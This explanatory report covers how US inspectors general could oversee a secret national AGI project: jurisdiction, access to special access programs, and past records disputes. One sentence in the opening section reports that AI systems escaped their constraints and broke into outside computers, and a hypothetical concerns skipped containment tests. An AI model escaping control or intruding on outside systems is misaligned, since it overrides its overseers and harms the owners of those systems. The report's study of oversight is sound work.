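# Inspectors general as a check on classified AI programs in the United States

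## What is an inspector general, and what makes a program hard to inspect?

An inspector general (IG) heads an audit and investigation office inside a United States federal agency. Congress establishes the post by law, and the IG reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, counted 70 IGs as of July 2026 in its primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), updated on August 11. The president nominates 35 of them, subject to Senate confirmation, to serve the cabinet departments and larger agencies. Agency heads appoint the other 35, who serve smaller boards and commissions and five offices in the legislative branch.

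The Inspector General of the Department of Defense (DoD IG) and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), both Senate-confirmed, come up repeatedly in connection with secret programs. The IC IG works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Congress created the IC IG's office in the 2010 Intelligence Authorization Act, according to ODNI's *ICIG Pages*.

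### Why Congress passed the 1978 Act

Some federal agencies had auditors and investigators long before 1978, but they often worked for the managers whose programs they checked. The problem with this became clear at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the federal IGs, recounts that in 1974 a House subcommittee under Congressman L. H. Fountain found that HEW lacked effective ways to investigate fraud in its programs. A House committee report of January 1976 recommended putting all of HEW's audit and investigation units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress enacted that model the same year and gave the Department of Energy an IG in 1977.

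At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1978, during a fraud scandal at the General Services Administration, which manages the government's buildings and purchasing, one senator cited reports that fraud, abuse and waste might cost the government $25 billion a year. Concern about such losses helped lead to the Inspector General Act of 1978, which extended the HEW model to 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill argued that it would remove "the inherent conflict of interest" in letting managers control audits of their own programs.

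Several witnesses warned Congress that the bill would have serious adverse consequences, and others doubted that parts of it were constitutional, probably because an inspector general would work inside the executive branch and also report to the legislature. Testimony from HEW's Secretary and its IG, who had already worked under such an arrangement, eased the concerns, and the bill passed with strong support from both parties. President Jimmy Carter signed it on October 12, 1978. CIGIE's *Establishing the Inspectors General* quotes him calling the new officials "perhaps the most important new tools in the fight against fraud."

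Congress was mainly concerned with stolen and wasted money when it passed the Inspector General Act, but the Act's language is broader. It also requires an inspector general (IG) to keep the agency head and Congress informed of "other serious problems, abuses, and deficiencies" in the agency's programs, and those words could cover a dangerous technical program. The Congressional Research Service expects that IGs may face growing demand for reviews of specialized or technical programs, some of them in new policy areas.

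### What an IG does

IGs do three main kinds of work. The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, used all three on the problem of how long veterans wait for medical care.

| Kind of review | What the IG usually examines | Example from the VA |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A whole program, often across many sites | Waiting times and access to care at multiple medical facilities in one regional network |
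| Inspection or evaluation | One aspect of a program, or one site | Access to care and quality of care at a single facility |
| Investigation | The conduct of particular employees, contractors or grant recipients | Staff at one facility who allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals |

An audit must meet standards for evidence and documentation set by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own audit agency. Inspections follow less demanding standards written by CIGIE, so an IG who needs an answer soon has a reason to prefer an inspection. Investigations can lead directly to an indictment, a dismissal or a repayment, whereas audits and inspections typically end in recommendations.

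An inspector general's work can have high stakes. CBS News' *What is an inspector general and what do they do?* describes two cases from court papers filed in 2025 by IGs who had been dismissed. Michael Missal, formerly of the VA, investigated unexplained deaths at a West Virginia hospital and identified a nursing assistant who later pleaded guilty to multiple murders. Larry Turner, formerly of the Department of Labor, estimated that thieves had taken $191 billion in pandemic unemployment money. Both accounts come from the IGs themselves, in a lawsuit over their jobs, but they give an idea of the range of IG work.

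An IG has a right to direct access to the agency's records and can subpoena documents, interview people under oath and hire staff independently. The office also takes complaints from employees, whose identities it must protect. An agency head generally cannot block an audit or investigation, but some hold a prohibition power, which lets them stop an IG's inquiry on national-security grounds. CBS News states the general rule without this exception. That summary is good enough for most agencies, but the exception matters a great deal for secret work.

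An IG cannot order an agency to stop a program. If an IG learned that a government laboratory was running hazardous tests without the approvals its own rules require, the IG could document the breach, recommend that the laboratory suspend the tests, refer evidence of a crime to prosecutors and inform Congress. But the tests would continue until someone with authority over the laboratory, such as the agency head or the president, stopped them or Congress cut off the money.

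This limit follows from the reasoning behind the Act. The House committee wanted an auditor with "no program operating responsibilities." An official who could start and stop programs would have such responsibilities, and would sooner or later be auditing the results of his or her own decisions. The limit keeps an IG independent, but it also means that an IG's findings change nothing unless somebody else acts on them.

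### Reporting to the agency head and to Congress

Congress tried to make sure that someone would act on an IG's findings by having each IG report to both the agency head and Congress. The agency head, who has general supervision of the IG, receives the findings first, so management can fix the problem. Congress receives them too, and it controls the agency's budget and can hold hearings. Managers who are tempted to ignore an awkward finding know that the congressional committees will probably hear about it.

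Most IGs write a routine report every six months and give it to the agency head by April 30 and October 31. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to the relevant committees, and may add comments but may not alter the text. The agency must make the report public within 60 days of receiving it. The IG must post individual audits and inspections online within three days of giving the agency head the final version.

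An IG who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must immediately report it to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven calendar days. The report is informally called a seven-day letter.

Both channels run through the agency head's office, so they depend on an agency head who obeys the law, and the president can remove any Senate-confirmed IG after giving Congress notice. IGs can also be pressured through their budgets. Executive-branch IGs draw up their own budget requests, and if an IG comments that the president's proposed sum would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, those comments must go to Congress with the budget. At an ordinary agency, publication provides a further check, because a newspaper may still report a finding that the agency head ignores and the committees overlook, but a classified program loses most of that check.

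### Classification, compartments and being read in

The United States government sorts secret information into levels, mainly Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level.

For the most sensitive work, officials restrict access further through compartmented programs, which are open only to people whom the government has individually approved. A Top Secret clearance alone is not enough. Officials describe a person who has formally received access as "read in." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that a compartment is a control system within a classification level, not a separate level. In the intelligence agencies, the DNI or the DNI's principal deputy can create a new top-level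 control system after finding that the threat to specific information is "exceptional," so the normal rules for that level would not protect it.

The Defense Department's main legal form of compartmented program is the special access program (SAP). An older term is "black" program, which Maroni (1989) set out to explain to members of Congress in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group with a long interest in government secrecy, distinguishes acknowledged SAPs, whose existence officials may confirm, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is classified. "Waived" SAPs are even more closely held.

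The waiver limits what most members of Congress learn about a special access program (SAP). Under *10 USC 119*, the Secretary of Defense sends the defense committees a report on SAPs by March 1 each year, with a brief description of each program in the budget, its milestones and its costs. A new SAP may not begin until the committees have had notice of it for 30 days. But the Secretary may leave information out of the required reports, case by case, if he or she decides that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must give that information and the reason for the waiver to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee, a total of eight people by the Federation of American Scientists' count.

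Similar rules apply at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Under another section of the U.S. Code, its administrator may waive even the notice and the 30-day wait, but must again explain the decision to the senior members. Congress pushed back a little in December 2021 by amending the U.S. Code section *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. The amendment barred the Secretary of Defense and the DNI from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, and defined those programs to include SAPs. The text does not make clear how that bar fits with a briefing for eight people.

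### Who can check a program that outsiders cannot see

Reporters and other outsiders can scrutinize an ordinary government program using budget documents, released records and people willing to talk. In a compartmented program, the budget line may be hidden, an official who talks risks prosecution, and the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to agency records, exempts properly classified material. Courts can review a program only if someone sues, which is hard to do when the program's existence is secret. If someone does sue, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

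Secrecy also removes scrutiny by competitors. A company that loses a public contract can protest the award or show that it could have done the work better or more cheaply, but firms outside the compartment cannot contest an award they don't know about. The loss of outside scrutiny would be especially large for AI, because customers, academic researchers and rival laboratories probe commercial models after release and publish what they find. If a model stayed inside a compartment, only people the government chose to give access could test it.

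That leaves a few insiders to check these programs. Every year, the DNI must revalidate or end each of the intelligence agencies' controlled access programs, and a 2022 law requires the DNI to brief congressional committees on each one at least twice a year. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system from the National Archives, can have its director and at most one other employee read in to a given program. For the most sensitive programs, access may be limited to the director. Two people can check whether a program follows the secrecy rules, but they could hardly audit a large research effort. An IG has professional auditors and investigators, the power to subpoena documents and a legal claim to the agency's records. IGs carry so much weight in debates about secret programs because they have all three, although their staff must be read in like everyone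 else.

### What a national AGI project would be

A national artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a narrower version, in which the government brings development under its direct control and the AI equals humans in every cognitive area. The broader definition also covers private companies that build such a system under government direction. Share ownership alone does not qualify, because a government can own shares without deciding what a company builds. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats government stakes mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth that AI produces. Private companies do most frontier AI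 development today, but as early as 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

By late 2026, the government's role in AI and the oversight of that role had become political issues. In June, President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" between the public and the AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Within days, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed this direction, while Ackerman (2026) later argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a technology this dangerous should not stay in private hands. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted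 an amendment text, dated June 16, that called for an assessment of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its chain of command, size and location. Over the summer, AI systems escaped their constraints and broke into outside computers, and on October 4 Trump put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force coordinates policy and is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Clayton reports on this work directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, and he also heads the office in which the IC IG sits.

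## Which inspector general would oversee a secret AI project?

Which inspector general (IG) would oversee a secret AI project depends on where the government puts it. An IG covers one agency, or the programs that a particular official controls, and no IG is assigned to cover AI across the government. Two secret projects could train the same kind of model for the same purpose but have different IGs, who work under different officials and report to different committees of Congress.

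### The main offices and where they came from

| Inspector general | Who appoints the IG | Supervisor | What the IG covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC IG | The president, with Senate confirmation | The DNI | Programs and activities within the DNI's responsibility and authority |
| DoD IG | The president, with Senate confirmation | The Secretary of Defense | The whole department, including the military services and the defense intelligence agencies |
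| CIA IG | The president, with Senate confirmation | The CIA director | The CIA |
| IGs of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Reconnaissance Office | The president, with Senate confirmation | The agency's director | That agency |
| IGs of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | The agency's director | The agency's director | That agency |
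| Energy Department IG | The president, with Senate confirmation | The Secretary of Energy | The whole department, including nuclear weapons work and the national laboratories |

For decades, the CIA's director chose the agency's in-house inspector general. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congressional investigators concluded that the CIA needed a more independent inspector general, and in 1989 Congress established one by statute, under what is now 50 U.S.C. 3517.

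The IC IG has a similar history. A 2004 law let the DNI decide whether to set up an IG's office, and in 2010 Congress replaced that arrangement with a statutory post. Under the U.S. Code, the president must choose the IC IG without regard to political affiliation. The nominee needs experience in intelligence or national security and proven ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations. A nominee could meet these requirements without knowing anything about computing, so the IC IG might depend heavily on technical staff when overseeing an AI project.

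Congress created the DoD IG in 1982. The U.S. Code bars members of the armed forces, active or reserve, from holding the post, and lets the IG start audits and investigations anywhere in the department. The Secretary of Defense has only general supervision over most of this work. But when an audit requires information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, the IG works under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control." An audit of a secret AGI project would almost certainly require such information.

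The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Defense Department but has its own IG. The NSA's director chose that IG until 2014, when Congress gave the choice to the president.

### When several IGs have a claim

These jurisdictions overlap. The NSA belongs both to the Defense Department and to the intelligence community, the group of 18 agencies and offices that the DNI oversees. The NSA's own IG, the DoD IG and the IC IG could therefore all have jurisdiction over an NSA program.

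When the IC IG and another intelligence agency's IG both have jurisdiction over a matter, the U.S. Code requires them to decide quickly which one will handle it, to avoid duplicating work. They can ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which the IC IG chairs and which includes every IG who oversees part of the intelligence community. The Forum has no authority over its members. If it cannot settle a dispute between the IC IG and a department's IG, the two must submit the question to the DNI and the head of that department. Those officials may be responsible for the program the IGs want to examine.

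The IG who does the review must share the results with any other IG who had jurisdiction. That is useful because a finding about an NSA system might also matter to the DoD IG.

But these rules only determine who does a review once an IG wants to do one. They don't require any IG to start one. Each of the three possible IGs might assume that another office is watching the program, and if the program is compartmented, some of them might not know it exists.

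### A project in the DNI's office

Suppose the government starts a secret national AGI project. The project's rules require a containment test before each large training run, to check whether the model can break out of the computers that hold it. An engineer on the project learns that managers have skipped the test twice to save time.

If the project belonged to the DNI's office, the IC IG would have the clearest claim to oversee it. The engineer could complain to the IC IG, who may investigate rule violations and "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety." The IC IG would have to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant problems.

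The main difficulty would be that the DNI, who supervises the IC IG and can stop a review on national-security grounds, would also be responsible for the project. A cabinet secretary with a huge department might never have heard of the skipped tests, but the DNI runs a much smaller office and would probably be closer to the decision to skip them, with more reason to worry about what a review might find.

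Some of the evidence might also be at an Energy Department laboratory, because a large training run needs a lot of computing power and the project might borrow it from one. The IC IG has a right to records that relate to the DNI's programs, which should include the training logs. But its right of access to people covers only employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, and most of the laboratory's computer staff would be neither. The Energy Department IG would have a better claim to interview them, but might know nothing about the project.

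### A Defense special access program

In a Defense SAP, the engineer would go to the DoD IG. The DoD IG has the largest of the IG offices that might oversee a secret AI project, and it would still have jurisdiction if the Secretary moved the project from, for example, the Air Force to a central research office. Its routine reports go to the armed services committees, among others, and not primarily to the intelligence committees, so the project's location also affects which members of Congress are likely to hear about the skipped tests.

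The Defense Department already has an office that might run such a project. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office," according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office supports the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for analyzing intelligence and finding targets. Its existing programs continue under the new name, and the DoD IG still covers them.

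Other secret AI work may be spread across several departments. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a June 2026 executive order that provides for classified benchmarking, or standardized testing, of AI models. The order also gives cyber-defense tasks to both the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which have separate IGs. A computer wrote the summary and no editor had yet reviewed it, so it is weak evidence of who runs the tests.

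Private contractors would create another gap. A company might train a model with its own money, skip its own tests and only then sell the model to the SAP. The DoD IG could examine what the company told the department and whether it met the terms of its contract. It would be much harder for the IG to investigate what happened in the company's laboratory before the contract, because no IG has general jurisdiction over private AI development. In a national AGI project that relied on private companies, a large part of the work could take place before any contract.

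### The CIA or the NSA

If the engineer worked at the CIA, they would go to the CIA IG, who works under the CIA director. The IC IG might also claim jurisdiction, because the DNI has authority over much of the intelligence budget. The DoD IG would have no general jurisdiction over a CIA project, even if the project's main customer were the military. If the CIA handed the finished model to a military command, the DoD IG would oversee the risk of using it, but the record of the skipped tests would remain under the CIA IG's jurisdiction.

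The CIA IG is supposed to send the results of a shared review to the other IGs with jurisdiction. But this rule would not apply if the CIA IG had sole jurisdiction over the tests, and the DoD IG might then learn of the problem only if CIA managers or the CIA IG chose to mention it.

More than one inspector general (IG) could oversee an NSA project. The NSA's own IG knows the agency best and would probably investigate first, while the DoD IG could examine how the rest of the department used the model. The NSA's director has traditionally also led Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. If the director used the NSA's model in a Cyber Command operation, the NSA IG would no longer have the clearest claim to oversee its use, even though the same person led both organizations.

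### An Energy Department laboratory

Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. The department's IG covers that contract work, so if the engineer worked for a laboratory contractor, that IG would be the natural place to take the complaint.

The department is already carrying out a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) says the Energy Secretary is to bring the laboratories' researchers, supercomputers and data together in one system. The order calls for a "closed-loop" platform for experiments,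 meaning that an AI system can use the results of one experiment to plan the next. CIO Dive reports that this American Science and Security Platform will provide computing power, AI models and secure access to federal datasets, among other things.

The Genesis Mission is a public Energy Department program to speed up scientific research. It is not a secret AGI project, but it brings together much of what such a project would need. If the department added a classified project to it, the department's IG would have jurisdiction without any change in the law.

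National laboratories regularly do research that other agencies pay for, which makes jurisdiction less clear. If the CIA sponsored the AGI project at a laboratory, the Energy Department IG could examine the laboratory and its contractor, while the CIA IG could examine the agency's instructions and spending. An investigator would need evidence from both agencies to establish whether the laboratory skipped the containment tests on its own or because the CIA had demanded faster results. The Energy Department IG belongs to the intelligence IGs' Forum, because the department has an intelligence office, so the two IGs could discuss the case there once they found out that they were looking at the same project.

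### The White House

The Executive Office of the President includes the National Security Council staff, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the president's science office. It has no statutory IG. If White House staff ran the project themselves, the engineer might have no IG to go to.

Agency IGs could still examine parts of the project. If the Defense Department lent it 50 employees and paid for its computers, the DoD IG could examine what those employees did and how the money was spent. But if a White House official decided to skip the tests, an agency IG could document the effects but would have no clear right to question the official or obtain the official's papers.

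Iran-Contra is an earlier example of this gap. National Security Council staff ran much of that operation, but Congress responded by giving the CIA a statutory inspector general and left the council's staff without one.

The proposed OMB Inspector General Act (H.R. 2221) would fill a small part of the gap by creating an IG for OMB, which prepares the president's budget and controls the release of money to agencies. That IG could examine how OMB handled funding for a secret project and whether it held back or redirected money that Congress had approved. The bill would not create an IG for the National Security Council staff or the president's personal advisers, so they could still run a project without one.

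### Who covers the Super Intelligence Force?

It is harder to tell which inspector general would oversee the Super Intelligence Force, because the DNI leads it but it works for the White House. Trump's social media post announcing the force, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), cites no statute or executive order.

ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the task force to an executive order that Trump signed on September 29. That appears to be a mistake, because nothing in the order creates a task force. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose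 a legal definition of the new term.

The Force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the members the charter reportedly names. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The article mentions no separate staff or budget, so most of the people probably come from the members' agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

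Clayton kept his intelligence post while leading it. He took office as DNI on August 3, according to Financial Express, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described him as holding both jobs on October 19. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, still called him the head of the American intelligence services.

The IC IG could argue that a body the DNI leads must fall within the DNI's "responsibility and authority." But that phrase most naturally refers to the DNI's intelligence duties, and the Force's work extends to agriculture, transportation and the water supply. The Force also reports to the White House, and KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes it as a White House group. The IC IG probably has jurisdiction over what the DNI's own employees do for the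 Force, but a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over the Force as a whole.

The other members' agencies have IGs too, though Vance's office does not. The DoD IG could examine Michael's staff, and the IGs at the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management could examine the staff of the members from those agencies. A decision the members made together might therefore leave evidence in several agencies without clearly falling under any one IG's jurisdiction. If the IC IG and the DoD IG disagreed about which of them should review an intelligence matter before the Force, and their Forum could not settle it, the question would go to Clayton and Hegseth, who are both members.

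The Justice Department's arrangement is much simpler. Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a separate task force on October 13 to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI, and made it the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, ExecutiveGov reported. The Justice Department's IG oversees the task force because it is part of that department.

The gap in coverage of the Super Intelligence Force may not matter much for now, because the Force gives advice and coordinates policy. Much of the checking that the administration has discussed with AI companies is private. According to iDNES.cz, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to first meet by January 31, 2027. IGs have no formal role in that arrangement.

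The gap would matter far more if Trump put the Force in charge of building something. That could become a possibility if the Force's report on the government's role in AI, due in early 2027, recommends a national project. Congress could investigate such a project without an IG, although the White House might resist its demands for documents. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have already promised inquiries into AI companies and their ties to the White House.

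## Can an inspector general see inside a compartmented program?

An inspector general (IG) has a broad legal right to see the records of a compartmented program. But to use that right, the IG must first know that the program exists, and officials must then approve the IG's staff for access. The National Security Agency began a secret surveillance program in October 2001. The Justice Department's IG had a legal right to his department's records on it from the start, but he did not open a review until about five years later.

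### The legal right to records

The access clause of the Inspector General Act of 1978, now in section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, entitles an IG to "timely access to all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other materials" that the agency has and that relate to the programs the IG oversees. This right applies despite any other law, unless a federal statute expressly refers to the IG and limits the IG's access.

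The clause doesn't mention classification, but it matters for secret programs because the government classifies most secrets under an executive order, not a statute. A program's security manual and nondisclosure agreements aren't statutes either. Section 406 therefore doesn't support an official who withholds a file from an IG only because it is Top Secret. The DoD IG is in a weaker position because a statute in the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense bar that IG from information about intelligence and other sensitive matters.

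Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself, provide a sufficient rationale" for refusing materials to the IC IG. The words "in and of itself" leave officials some room to argue for refusal on other grounds, such as that a file has nothing to do with the DNI's programs. Employees and contractors who fail to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts. But the DNI, or an official acting on the DNI's recommendation, imposes the penalty, so it would be little help if the DNI had ordered the refusal.

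An IG cannot subpoena a federal agency, so if the IG's own agency refuses to hand over records, the IG has to rely on pressure. The IG must report an unreasonable refusal to the agency head without delay. Under a 2022 amendment, if the records still haven't arrived 30 days after that report, the IG must notify the appropriate committees of Congress. A month is short for an ordinary audit, but an AI project might complete a training run in that time.

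### The Justice Department dispute

An earlier version of the access clause, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General*, gave IGs "access to all records" but lacked the word "timely" and the rule about other laws. The lack of that rule led to a long dispute at the Justice Department.

Danielle Brian, who led the Project On Government Oversight, a group that campaigns for stronger IGs, described the dispute to a Senate committee. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "'All' Means 'All'"* (2015), she said the FBI had for years given the Justice Department's IG free access to some of its most sensitive records. Then FBI lawyers began to object that other laws restricted who could see certain kinds of information, such as grand jury material, wiretapped conversations and consumer credit reports. They also listed the identities of informants and anything under a nondisclosure agreement.

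In some cases the FBI would provide the records only if FBI or Justice Department officials approved. The department's IG, Michael Horowitz, testified that the FBI's position had impeded or delayed several reviews. One concerned national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, internet and financial records without a judge's approval. The Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General eventually released the records to the IG, but only after his staff had spent a lot of time arguing for them.

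In August 2014, 47 IGs wrote to Congress to protest restrictions at the Justice Department and two other agencies. One of these agencies was the Peace Corps, where the IG had sought restricted reports of sexual assault. The IG got access only after two years of discussions, two congressional hearings and a hold on the nomination of the agency's director.

Congress first tried to solve the problem through the budget. The appropriations law for 2015 barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its IG timely access to records. The Drug Enforcement Administration then handed over files it had contested, but the FBI continued to withhold some material, including material for a review of how it used telephone data collected under the Patriot Act.

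In July 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, sided with the FBI. Its lawyers concluded that specific confidentiality laws overrode the general right to "all records" because the Inspector General Act did not clearly show that Congress intended otherwise. The department could still share wiretap material for many reviews, but perhaps not for a financial audit only loosely connected to law enforcement. The lawyers also found the 2015 spending ban too unclear to change their conclusion.

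The opinion had a reasonable legal basis, since courts often treat a specific law as an exception to a general one. Grand jury secrecy also protects people whom prosecutors investigate but never charge. But the opinion let the department decide, case by case, what its own IG could see. Charles Tiefer, a former lawyer for the House of Representatives, warned that the department could now make material secret by issuing a grand jury subpoena for it. Other agencies quickly used the opinion too. Brian reports that the head of the Internal Revenue Service cited it to refuse a request from the IG who oversees tax administration, and that the Commerce Department apparently relied on it.

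Congress overrode the opinion with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 16, 2016, which added the word "timely" and the rule about other laws. Under the Act, if a confidentiality law doesn't mention IGs, that is a reason to give them the records, although the Justice Department had previously treated it as a reason to withhold them.

Most IGs must use a separate procedure to get grand jury material. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide on a request and may refuse it on several grounds, including a serious threat to national security, but must explain any refusal to Congress. The Justice Department's own IG is exempt.

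Under the 2016 Act, an official should not be able to use a nondisclosure agreement as a reason to keep an IG out of a secret AI program. The Act is less useful against delay, because it does not define "timely" as a fixed number of days.

### How IG staff get into a special access program

The DoD IG's legal right to records doesn't get an auditor through the door of a special access program (SAP). Two documents that took effect on September 12, 2024, set the main rules for that: the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), which is a directive, and the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a more detailed instruction. Both apply to the DoD IG's office. An auditor would go through roughly these steps:

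1. Someone who already has access to the SAP formally nominates the auditor and explains why the auditor needs to know about it.
2. Security staff check the auditor's clearance, background investigation and eligibility. The auditor also becomes subject to random polygraph examinations.
3. The nominator submits an access request, which a designated official reviews and forwards.
4. An official with approval authority makes the decision.
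5. The auditor signs an indoctrination and nondisclosure agreement.

The type of SAP determines which official acts in the fourth step. Fairly junior officials may approve access to SAPs that protect capabilities the department wants to share widely across the military. "Strategic Enabler" SAPs are more restricted, and approval normally comes from the director of a SAP office or the program's own manager. A secret AGI project would probably be in the restricted group, so its manager could be the person who decides whether to admit an auditor who wants to check the manager's work.

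The DoD IG can take an access request above the manager to the director of the department's SAP Central Office, who may approve access to any SAP unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense has expressly withheld that authority. The same office serves parts of the department that have no SAP office of their own, which may include the DoD IG. An IG from outside the department, such as the IC IG, needs approval from the director or the Deputy Secretary. The director reports to the Deputy Secretary, so the department's top leadership would decide a serious dispute.

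Some of the rules help auditors. The directive allows access for people who will contribute to a program's "execution or oversight," so an official can't turn an auditor away just for having no part in the research. Access to a SAP normally includes access to the smaller compartments inside it. Each year the Deputy Secretary approves a structure that gives people in certain positions access to every SAP in the department. Including the DoD IG in that structure would avoid the need for a nomination each time.

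The Department of Defense's older rules were more explicit about auditors. *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) said that employees with audit, investigative or statutory oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know," although an official still decided how much access was necessary. The policy section of the 2024 instruction has no such sentence. The Department of Defense (2015) also stated in a manual on SAP security that nothing in it should impair the DoD IG's ability to do the job. Section 406 still overrides any directive, but an auditor in a dispute with a security officer would probably find it easier to cite the department's own rules.

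The DoD IG does gain access to SAPs in practice. The Federation of American Scientists says failures in two secret programs, the A-12 naval aircraft and the Timber Wind nuclear-powered rocket, triggered IG audits. More recently, the DoD IG evaluated whether security inspections of SAP contractors were working. The report was classified, but a records request produced a redacted version in August 2019, according to The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program*. These cases show that IGs can get access, but not how many SAPs no IG has ever entered.

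### Waived programs

A waiver under 10 U.S.C. 119 limits the reports that Congress receives. The statute, as printed in the U.S. Code, doesn't mention IGs, so a waiver doesn't change the DoD IG's legal right of access.

In practice, a waiver probably makes access harder to get. For an ordinary restricted special access program (SAP), the director of a SAP office may let the office's staff approve access. For a waived SAP, the director may delegate that decision only to the deputy director or an alternate, according to the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction. Fewer people also know about a waived program, so fewer people can nominate an auditor for access.

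The IG would have less support in Congress too. On each committee with jurisdiction, only the two senior members, the staff directors and one security manager may normally know about a waived SAP. If the department refused to hand over records, the DoD IG would still have to notify Congress after 30 days, but most committee members could not learn what the dispute was about.

### How an IG learns that a program exists

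An IG can't request the records of a program the IG doesn't know exists. 10 U.S.C. 119 requires notice of a new SAP to the defense committees but not to the DoD IG. The IG also has no seat on the SAP Oversight Committee, whose senior officials review the department's SAPs each year. Even the congressional committees may now be entitled to less information. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the requirement for annual SAP reports ended on December 31, 2021, although the requirement to give notice of new programs did not.

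The DoD IG's best source for finding unaudited programs is probably the department's own database of people with access to SAPs and facilities approved for SAP work. Under the DoD directive, the SAP Central Office must keep this information in a single database, which the IG could request under section 406. Otherwise, the IG would have to rely on a complaint from an employee, a question from Congress or a payment that an auditor could not explain.

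The law gives IGs even less help outside the Defense Department. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which dates from March 2022, covers secret programs in parts of the government that have no reporting rules of their own. It includes programs set up "at the direction of the President." The official in charge must notify the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader, then wait 30 days before starting the program. A secret AI project run by White House staff would probably fall under this law, so those four leaders would know about it, but no one would have to tell an IG.

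### The NSA surveillance program of 2001

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, in October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized an NSA surveillance program that intercepted certain international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The White House allowed very few people access to the program.

The NSA's own IG, whom the agency's director had chosen, appears to have had no access to the program until about August 2002, ten months after it began. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, but the Justice Department's IG did not open a review until November 2006, after the White House had agreed to clear his staff.

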